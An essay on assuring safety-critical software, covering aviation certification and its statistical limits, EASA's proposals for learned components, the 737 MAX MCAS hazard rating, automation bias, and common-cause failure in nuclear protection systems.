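The best evidence for the method is that aviation has been one of the safest forms of transport for decades, which Luettig and colleagues credit to its rigorous certification. One incident shows both how good this record is and how little it can prove. On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers on a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down at Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights with no other known failure of this kind.

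Even without the failure at Taipei, 8.7 million flights would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below one in 2.9 million flights. A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows one failure in 250 million four-hour flights. A large fleet can therefore fly for many years without coming close to confirming that the target has been met.

The record also can't show how much of the safety comes from the development process. Luettig and colleagues describe aviation safety as a series of imperfect layers, including backup systems, maintenance and training, each of which can catch what another misses. At Taipei, for example, the pilots caught the failure. No airline operates a comparable fleet whose software makers skipped the process, so there is nothing to compare the record with. Comparing level A software with level C software would not isolate the effect of the process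 either, because the two do different jobs.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much confidence a development method's past successes justify. If nobody knows in advance how good the method is, and all n products made with it have reached the required reliability, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. The calculation assumes that the projects are alike, but there is no accepted way to measure how much, for example, an automatic landing system resembles a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry out the pilot's commands. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a method's record supports "only modest claims".

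A supplier may try to rely on its product's record in use instead of on how it was developed. Ladkin describes a common case in which a company wants to use an existing operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than the 30 million that the arithmetic requires. But the calculation is valid only if the operating system will receive the same inputs in the same proportions as before, and Ladkin can't see how anyone could show this. Hidden dependencies are another problem. The developer of one moderately critical program assured assessors that the program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a jammer.

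Defenders of process assurance can reply that it was never meant to produce a failure rate. A regulator has to decide before the aircraft carries passengers, when there is no service record, and the process provides documents and test results that an outsider can check. There are also good reasons to think the steps work. For example, it is easy to see why test 1 would catch an "and" typed in place of an "or". The formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) leaves out such knowledge because it treats the method as a black box. Even Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs, gradual changes and keeping safety functions separate. They also accept that a good process and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

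The defenders are right that the process removes many faults of known kinds, but this doesn't show that the remaining faults will cause a failure less than once in a billion hours. A regulator can therefore rely on the process more safely if the system doesn't need perfect software, and Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems that way. Makers should still measure the failure rates they can, even if others are too difficult to measure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that makers can quantify software reliability in at least some cases. Standards are unlikely to require this because it isn't practical in every case, so a maker that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

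### A network that recognises lamps

Luettig and colleagues applied aviation's methods to a small learned system called ADIMA, which identifies devices plugged into an aircraft's computer. The prototype works with coloured LED lamps. At startup, it sends several currents through each connection and records the voltages, which form a curve that differs by colour. One neural network rejects curves unlike those it was trained on, and a second identifies the colour of the rest. Confusing two colours in the cabin lighting would only be annoying, but mistaking another device for a lamp could start a fire, which the team rated as catastrophic.

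As in the spoiler example, engineers can start by naming fire as the hazard and requiring the system to recognise each known lamp and reject everything else. They can't write the next, more detailed requirement, because the system uses measured curves instead of a written rule. EASA likewise says that passing requirements down from level to level may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour.

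Testers can still measure structural coverage for the network, but it no longer means much. The code contains few decisions, and every curve passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a test with one lamp could run nearly all of it. Full coverage of the spoiler program is evidence that the testers have tried each condition in the requirement, but the same figure for the network doesn't show whether it can tell red from green. Coverage can't reveal unwanted behaviour in the network either, because any such behaviour is in the weights, and every test uses those.

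Tests of a network also prove less. One landing with the spoilers armed and weight on the wheels can stand for many others, because the program treats them all alike. The developer of a lamp network can't group cases this way and can only count mistakes. By the same arithmetic as before, 3,000 independent test curves without a mistake support a claim of less than one mistake in 1,000. This may be enough for cabin lighting. But if a network examined ten camera images a second and any single mistake could destroy the aircraft, Butler and Finelli's calculation for a billion ten-hour flights would allow only one mistake in about 360 trillion images. No developer could collect a test set anywhere near that size.

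Luettig and colleagues showed that ADIMA met key objectives of EASA's proposed process for learned systems, but they concluded that the design needed further safeguards in case the network misidentified a device connected to the emergency lighting.

### Learning assurance

EASA calls its substitute for the missing steps "learning assurance". Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through the tests that check each stage. EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, so the diagram becomes a W. For the lamp network, a developer would work through roughly these steps:

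- Define the operating conditions, including which lamps the system will meet, at what temperatures and after how much wear.
- Collect data that represents those conditions, check the labels and record where everything came from.
- Keep separate data for training the network, for choosing between versions and for the final test. Otherwise the test could reward the network for memorising particular lamps.
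- Show that the network generalises, meaning that it does about as well on new lamps as on those used in training.
- Show that it is robust, meaning that small disturbances such as measurement noise don't change its answers and that it responds safely to unusual inputs.
- Check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the version that passed the tests, and monitor it in service.

These steps address the right problem. If a network's behaviour comes from its data, an assessor has to examine the data to find the cause of its mistakes. A good assessor could notice that the developer measured only new lamps, much as a good reviewer could notice that the spoiler requirement overlooks flooded runways. But requiring data to represent the operating conditions is easier than showing that they do. EASA warned in the 2024 issue of its concept paper that the paper's objectives were not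 yet definitive or detailed guidance, and Luettig and colleagues found too little in it about how to meet them. EASA has looked to research, including the MLEAP project, for practical ways to measure generalisation, robustness and the completeness of data.

EASA began turning the concept into regulation with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. The notice proposes specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group that helped draft it included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon. EASA planned a three-month consultation, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), but extended it to 10 March 2026.

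In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that developers would have to show that their data represents the operating conditions, trace its origins and keep their data sets independent. The proposal also initially restricts how critical a job an AI system may do and forbids safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers would have to retrain them elsewhere and introduce each new version through a controlled change.

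The limit on criticality is the best-supported part of the proposal, because it restricts learned components to functions whose failure rates regulators can measure. Confirming a rate below one failure in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 copies running continuously could complete in about four months. A regulator could then have better statistical evidence for a low-criticality learned component than anyone has for flight-control software, as long as service conditions match test conditions.

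For more critical jobs, regulators would have to trust the learning-assurance process itself, which has no comparable record in service. Luettig and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. When there are no past successes to count, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product a one-half chance of success, a figure that reflects only the lack of evidence.

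EASA has proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards; symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge; and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). It published the proposal, Issue 03 of the concept paper, on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August.

A second NPA is meant to connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation, including aircraft certification. EASA planned it for 2026, but on 2 December it was not among the newest entries on EASA's public list of consultations. EASA publishes consultations with selected parties separately. Until the rules are connected, EASA can still apply the concept paper to individual projects by agreement with the applicant.

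The FAA is working in the opposite order, gaining experience with applicants before it writes guidance. Its 2024 roadmap is a plan, not a means of compliance. The agency also supports a framework called the Overarching Properties, which lets an applicant propose its own argument for three claims. Luettig and colleagues describe them as intent (the specified behaviour is what people want), correctness (the system does what its developers specified) and innocuity (anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm). The flexibility is useful, but innocuity is hard to argue for a neural network, because engineers cannot identify its unneeded weights the way they can identify an unneeded line of code and show that it is harmless.

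A joint American and European industry group is writing a standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for learned components in aircraft. It was still unfinished in November 2024, when Luettig and colleagues reported that it would first cover less critical uses and networks trained on labelled examples.

### Machine-checked proof

Developers of conventional code can sometimes do better than testing by writing a mathematical proof that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. Another program can check each step of the proof. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini warned that such a proof may contain an error, and that its formal description of the program and its surroundings may not match the real world. They expected better techniques to reduce the first problem but not the second. They knew of no practical application for which a proof gave almost complete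 assurance.

Most developers did not use proofs because writing them required too much work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write some machine-checkable proofs, which reduces the work.

Regulators don't need to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because the checking program verifies it independently. EASA already suggests, similarly, that an AI tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. But regulators still have to trust the checker, and someone has to confirm that the specification matches what the engineers meant.

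If proofs took less work to produce, developers could make systems that contain a network safer. In a system like ADIMA, they could prove that the conventional code never sends more than a set current through a connection, whatever the network outputs. If that current is too weak to start a fire in any device that might be plugged in, the system is protected even when the network's output is wrong.

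The proof would not show that the network recognises lamps correctly, because that would require a formal specification of every curve a red lamp can produce, which a learned component lacks. A developer can prove narrower facts about a network, such as that measurement noise below a certain level won't change its answer for a particular curve, but the answer may still be wrong. Conventional software has a related limit. Even if a developer proved that the spoiler program meets its requirement for every possible input, the spoilers would still stay down on the flooded runway.

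## Rating a hazard by what the operator will do: MCAS

Before engineers can apply DO-178C, someone has to decide how bad a software failure would be, and that often depends on how the pilots would respond. Boeing expected pilots to correct a false activation of the 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) within seconds. In October 2018 and March 2019, two crews lost control of their aircraft after false activations, and 346 people died.

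### Three grades of failure

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule for the design of airliners, defines more exactly the three grades of failure behind software levels C, B and A. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or significantly increases the crew's workload. A hazardous failure greatly reduces safety margins, overloads the pilots so badly that they can't be relied on to do their tasks properly, or seriously injures or kills a few people other than the pilots. A catastrophic failure kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

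| Grade | How often it may happen | Usual figure per flight hour | May one failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Several times in the life of a fleet | 1 in 100,000 | Yes, if it is rare enough |
| Hazardous | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in 10 million | Yes, if it is rare enough |
| Catastrophic | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in a billion | No |

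The rule gives these limits only in words, and engineers customarily use the figures in the third column. The last column matters most for MCAS. The FAA assumes that any single failure will eventually happen, whatever its calculated probability, so a manufacturer cannot use a sensor's reliability to justify a design in which that sensor's failure alone could destroy the aircraft. The 2024 rule explicitly bans such designs, and FAA guidance from 1988 had already stated that a single failure could not, in general, count as extremely improbable.

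Whether a failure is rated major or hazardous can depend on whether the pilots would still cope. Engineers therefore have to predict how people will behave as well as how equipment will, and they have much better data on equipment.

### From fast turns to slow flight

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. Boeing's early tests showed that the new engines and housings pushed the nose up at a high angle of attack, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

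Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added MCAS, a function in the flight-control computer. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail that tilts to push the nose up or down. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, balancing it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS used it to change how heavy the column felt. Without MCAS, the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling requirements, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

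As first delivered, MCAS worked like this:

1. It became active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a limit that depended on speed.
2. It tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down.
3. When the measured angle fell below the limit, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

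The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight, high-speed turns. In March 2016, during the flight-test programme, it extended the function to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall. The computer looked up the size of its command in a table, to which Boeing added low-speed values. Christopher Hart, who chaired JATR, wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". On the accident flights, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine or ten seconds at a time, or about 2.5 degrees at its rate of 0.27 degrees per second.

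Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a version of it already flew on a military tanker. The JATR disagreed, citing important differences between the two versions.

### Two crashes and a landing

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS started again.

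The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered it each time, but not fully the last few times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight, with the same faulty reading. They also countered several activations before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

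Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed part of this movement and all of the next one, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew apparently used the cutout switches, as the earlier Lion Air crew had. The switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. This left only a hand wheel, which gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and as it gets further out of trim.

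The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have reconnected the motor and trimmed the nose up twice, very briefly. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

### Grading MCAS twice

Boeing rated a false activation as major in normal flight. It assumed pilots would easily recognise the stabiliser movement, could overcome it without unusual skill or strength, and would trim the aircraft back immediately. It also assumed they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches and then trimming by hand. These assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

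The rating assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in that time, which a pilot could easily correct. The crew would have more work but keep control, so the failure was rated "major". That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor if the sensor gave falsely high readings less than once in 100,000 flight hours.

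Without the assumption about the crew, the calculation has to allow for MCAS running for its full nine or ten seconds, which moves the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees. The pilots, busy with other alarms, might then trim back only one degree, and five seconds later MCAS would add another 2.5 degrees. After three such rounds, the stabiliser would be 4.5 degrees further nose-down than it should be. This can cause the loss of the aircraft, so the failure is catastrophic and the design has to change.

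| | Crew corrects within four seconds | Crew may not correct in time |
|---|---|---|
| Stabiliser movement | About 1 degree | About 2.5 degrees, possibly several times |
| Worst effect | More work for the crew | Loss of the aircraft |
| Grade | Major | Catastrophic |
| Allowed rate per flight hour | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Activation by one sensor | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Software level required | C | A |

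MCAS could meet the second grading with an ordinary design that compares the two sensors and switches the system off when they disagree. It would not need to identify which sensor was right, because Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as only minor. If each sensor read falsely high once in 100,000 hours, and the two failed independently, both would read falsely high in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

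Between these two gradings lies a question that the method never asks, namely how often crews would fail to correct the trim. The rate of crashes is roughly

rate of false activations × chance that the crew does not recover.

At one false activation per 100,000 hours, keeping the crash rate below one in a billion hours required crews to fail in fewer than one in 10,000 activations. Boeing's rating in effect assumed that crews would never fail, just as AECL had assumed that the Therac-25 would have no software errors. Two of the three crews that faced the fault in 2018 and 2019 crashed. Three flights are too few to establish a rate, but two crashes in three would be very unlikely if crews failed only once in 10,000 activations.

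Nobody could have reliably estimated how likely the crew was to make an error. A joint study by the FAA and industry had noted in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. In 2019 the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed, but manufacturers did not have to use them.

Boeing did use a stricter grade, hazardous, for an MCAS failure in part of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which the aircraft can fly. That grade allows one occurrence in ten million hours. Boeing's analysis assumed the aircraft would be in that part of the envelope only 1/1,000 of the time, so the equipment itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet that limit. JATR objected that the 1/1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation.

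### Where the four seconds came from

JATR found no studies to support the FAA's figures for pilots' recognition and reaction times. It traced the three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Autopilots have since become so reliable that pilots may no longer watch them as closely. The figures were also written for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it. In a NASA experiment, practising airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds and sometimes minutes.

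Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator. It wanted to know how they would respond to stabiliser movement whatever the cause, so it moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column grow heavy, with nothing else going wrong. A real sensor failure also shook the column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, each with its own checklist. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these simultaneous alerts would affect the crew's response.

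MCAS also didn't look like the fault pilots train for. Boeing expected crews to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS stopped after ten seconds or whenever the pilots trimmed, then started again five seconds later. Boeing considered repeated activations no worse than a single one because it assumed the crew would restore the trim each time.

JATR's other main finding was that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function. Descriptions of it were spread across several documents, and Boeing had reused parts of the previous 737's safety analysis without evaluating them sufficiently. The rules for modified aircraft encouraged this reuse by focusing on the parts that had changed, which did not include the sensors.

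To be cautious, Boeing had analysed the worst case for the sensors, in which one fails completely while the other gives a wrong reading, and had rated it as catastrophic. Boeing did not update that analysis when it added MCAS, because the rating could not get any worse. But MCAS had made it dangerous for one sensor to give a wrong reading even while the other still worked, which was much more likely than the worst case. An analyst who looks only at the worst combination of failures will miss such a change.

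Boeing's analyses also lagged behind the design. Its last safety assessment of the MCAS software covered Revision C of the requirements, which included only the high-speed function. Revision D extended MCAS to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. JATR found no documented safety analysis of either later revision. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator after the low-speed change, and they left the rating unchanged. But this test used the same assumptions as before, so it could hardly have shown that they were wrong.

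### Correct code

The MCAS code did what Boeing had specified, though MCAS is often called a software failure. In simplified form, the requirement was to trim the nose down if the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack was above the limit. A tester could feed in an angle of 40 degrees, and the program would pass by commanding the right movement. That test would not show what happens when the sensor reports 40 degrees but the true angle is 15.

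DO-178C largely takes requirements as given, so moving the software from level C to level A would not have exposed the error. A catastrophic rating, which requires level A, would still have helped. It does not allow a design in which a single failure can activate the system, so Boeing would have had to change the design before anyone wrote the code.

The aircraft also had a defect of the kind that checking against requirements can catch. An "AOA DISAGREE" message was supposed to warn the pilots of every 737 MAX when the two sensors differed, but it appeared only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) records this as a failure to meet the design requirements. The message might have helped the crews understand the fault, but it would not have stopped MCAS.

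Process assurance in a wider sense does cover requirements. Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, an earlier edition of aviation's standard for developing whole systems, which includes checking that requirements and assumptions are right. JATR found many instances where Boeing's process did not meet the standard's objectives. For example, Boeing recorded its assumptions separately from its requirements, so an engineer who changed a requirement might not see which assumptions it depended on. JATR also thought Boeing used its hazard assessments to document a design it had already settled on rather than to find out what the design needed.

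A better process might have caught the error, but only if someone had questioned the four-second assumption. Boeing's instructions for safe design told engineers to remove a hazard or design protection against it before relying on the pilots. For MCAS, Boeing relied on the pilots first, which JATR described as contrary to the instructions.

### Two sensors and a new rule

Boeing's redesign is roughly what a catastrophic grade would have required. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a set amount. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the column. The first change deals with the faulty sensor. The other two limit the damage if something else activates MCAS by mistake, including a fault nobody has thought of.

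The FAA asked a board of experts who did not normally work on the 737's certification to evaluate the redesign. In November 2020 the board found it compliant and safe. Simulator tests had revealed a possible failure of the flight-control computer's processor and memory, and Boeing added monitors to detect it. Pilots also had to complete a session in a full flight simulator. The board left several broader tasks for later. One, which needed a longer-term solution from Boeing, was to give the warning of disagreeing airspeeds an appropriate priority among the other alerts.

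In September 2019 the NTSB had made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to:

- have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a fault
- require the same of the manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners
- inform foreign regulators, whose aircraft may rest on similar assumptions
- develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and then write them into its rules
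- develop standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then require such systems.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. It also directed the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers to assess how significant design changes affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times.

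The FAA's rule on system safety assessments took effect on 26 September 2024. It makes the ban on catastrophic single failures explicit for most aircraft systems and requires systems to give pilots the information they need to respond in time. But it mainly addresses latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, made between 1999 and 2014. The list includes none of the seven recommendations from 2019.

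One of the four, from 2014, is closely related to MCAS. In it, the NTSB asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA published guidance in response with the 2024 rule, ten years later and more than seven years after it certified the 737 MAX.

The rule would probably have stopped the original MCAS if Boeing had rated a false activation as catastrophic, but it would not have forced Boeing to choose that rating. The rule itself sets no response time for pilots and doesn't require manufacturers to test their assumptions with every alert sounding at once. The reform has therefore done more to specify what follows from a rating than to ensure the rating is correct.

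### When a person checks a learned component

Manufacturers of learned components often rely on an operator in the same way. They may accept that a component will make mistakes, because a pilot, controller or doctor is supposed to notice them. EASA sorts AI systems in aviation into four levels by the role that people play:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions.
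- Level 1 helps a person to analyse information or decide.
- Level 2 decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it.
- Level 3 acts with little or no human intervention at the time.

These levels describe who acts, not how much harm a mistake could do. A level 1 system that advises a pilot during an emergency may be more dangerous than a level 3 system that dims the cabin lights, so a regulator needs the hazard grade as well as the level. If the grade assumes that someone will correct the system's mistakes, the regulator also needs evidence that people do correct them.

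EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. People may trust a system too much or too little, and EASA suggests that regulators ask whether people can realistically do what is expected of them in both normal and abnormal conditions. MCAS was not a learned component, but it fits the description of level 2 because it acted by itself and the pilots could override it. The pilots' oversight was weak from the start because Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual around the time it extended the function to low speeds.

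Experienced people can miss an AI system's mistakes even when they have all the information they need and there is no emergency. In a 2023 experiment on automation bias, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time. When it was wrong, many radiologists followed it, and the very experienced chose correctly only about 46% of the time and the least experienced about 20%.

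A learned component's mistakes are harder for operators to notice than MCAS's were for the 737 pilots. The pilots could see the trim wheel move and feel the heavy column, but a wrong rating on a scan looks just like a right one, so the operator has to redo much of the work to find the mistake. As the component improves, mistakes become rarer, so people get less practice at finding them and have less reason to look. JATR's point about autopilots also applies, because a response time measured while people distrust a machine may not hold once they rely on it.

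### Operators as protection

This is not a reason for designers to remove the operator. JATR blamed accidents on human limitations, but in the same passage it attributed aviation's safety record directly to human capabilities. In the five years before its report, about one in every 2.5 to 3 million airliner flights worldwide ended in a fatal crash. When automation kept pushing the aircraft's nose down, the first Lion Air crew landed it using a procedure that nobody had written for MCAS. The pilots at Taipei also made up for the failure of their flight-control computers.

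Accident reports understate how much crews contribute to safety. Investigators examine every crash in detail, but a fault that the crew corrects may leave only a line in a maintenance log. Pilots would look like a source of danger if we counted only crashes, while a record of only safe landings would have supported Boeing's assumption. People are also the only protection against some faults that the designers did not foresee, because no one can write a rule or collect training data for those faults.

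The better lesson from MCAS is to treat the operator as one layer of protection with its own failure rate. A manufacturer can measure that rate for frequent tasks. Airports, for example, insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and record how many the screeners notice. A hospital could similarly add scans with known mistakes to a radiologist's ordinary work.

How operators respond to a component's errors can greatly change the hazard. Suppose a learned component misses 20 of every 1,000 tumours at each of two hospitals. If radiologists at the first hospital catch 90% of those misses, two tumours per 1,000 remain undetected. If radiologists at the second tend to accept the component's answers and catch only half, ten remain undetected. Testing the component alone would give the same result at both hospitals.

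Pilots' responses to rare emergencies are harder to measure, because a pilot in a simulator expects something to go wrong and a manufacturer can stage only the faults it has thought of. For a catastrophic hazard, it is safer to protect the system by design before relying on the crew, as Boeing's own instructions required but Boeing neglected to do.

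## Backup systems that fail together: nuclear protection software

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, which protects the aircraft unless both give the same wrong reading. Nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor and start its cooling when a measurement passes a safe limit, use backups in the same way. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (Dorman, 2022), a policy paper from the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the concern that one cause could disable several parts of such a system to the mid-1960s. Software increased this concern because every copy of a program contains the same design faults.

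### One in a million or one in 20,000

Redundancy means installing more equipment than a job needs, so that if some of it fails, the rest can still do the job. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk, for example, has four channels, and any two can shut the reactor down. A single broken channel can't prevent a necessary shutdown or cause an unnecessary one.

Suppose a simpler system has two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands. If instead 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, shared causes disable both channels 50 times in a million demands. Coincidence adds about one more joint failure, for a total of about 51.

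| Share of failures with a common cause | Demands on which both channels fail, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| All | 1,000 |

Engineers call this common-cause failure. Once it causes most joint failures, making channels more reliable or adding more of them helps much less than it would if channels failed independently. If each channel failed only once in 10,000 demands but 5% of the failures still had a common cause, joint failures would become ten times rarer instead of a hundred times. A third channel exposed to the same causes would hardly help.

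The remedy is diversity, which means using channels different enough that one cause is unlikely to disable them all. One channel can drop control rods into the core, and another can inject boron, which absorbs neutrons, into the cooling water. Channels can also use different technologies, such as a computer and hard-wired switches. Diversity can be incomplete, as in Welbourne's example, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, of a steam-driven and an electric pump that feed the same boilers.

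Welbourne, who had worked for a British nuclear contractor, also explains why reactors need diversity. Many regulators want the combined frequency of all radioactive releases to be less than about once in a million years. Some faults that require a shutdown, such as a loss of water to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year, so the protection must fail less than once in ten million demands. But because people make errors in design, manufacture and operation, engineers can't justify claiming that any single system fails less often than about once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, however many identical channels it has. They therefore need two different systems, and they can multiply the two failure probabilities only if the systems are independent.

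### Twenty-seven programs

In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming to produce independent software. Separate teams write several programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output most of them agree on.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Nancy Leveson, who later investigated the Therac-25, and John Knight tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then gave all 27 programs the same million inputs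 and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs, eight did. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that redoes the calculation.

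Programmers who had never met made the same mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, not the specification. Experience didn't prevent such mistakes. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

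Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, that the tests were inadequate, that the task was too small to allow much diversity, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own later experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among 82 faults detected before acceptance.

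Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments for which failure rates were available. Counting identical faults is also a poor test of independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not tested for independence, but a NASA-led team had, using 20 programs. That team, which included one of the critics, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

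The critics had a better point about voting when they objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed. That is true of an aircraft's flight controls, which must keep working. But a reactor can shut down whenever two programs disagree, so the dangerous case is when both wrongly keep it running.

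Knight and Leveson found that voting still made the software more reliable. A single program failed on average on about 700 of the million inputs, while a majority of three failed on about 40, an improvement of about 18 times. An engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently would have predicted about one failure from the published rates, an improvement of several hundred times.

### Darlington's two computers

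While this argument continued, Ontario Hydro was finishing a nuclear station at Darlington, near Toronto. Each of its reactors has two shutdown systems, one that drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1994). Ontario Hydro had decided in 1982 to let computers make all the shutdown decisions in both systems.

The designers deliberately gave the two systems different types of computer and different languages, with about 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 of Pascal, according to Kelly in *Parnas Tables*. Welbourne understood that each system was claimed to fail about once in 10,000 demands and that the two were treated as independent. If they were independent, both would fail together about once in 100 million demands.

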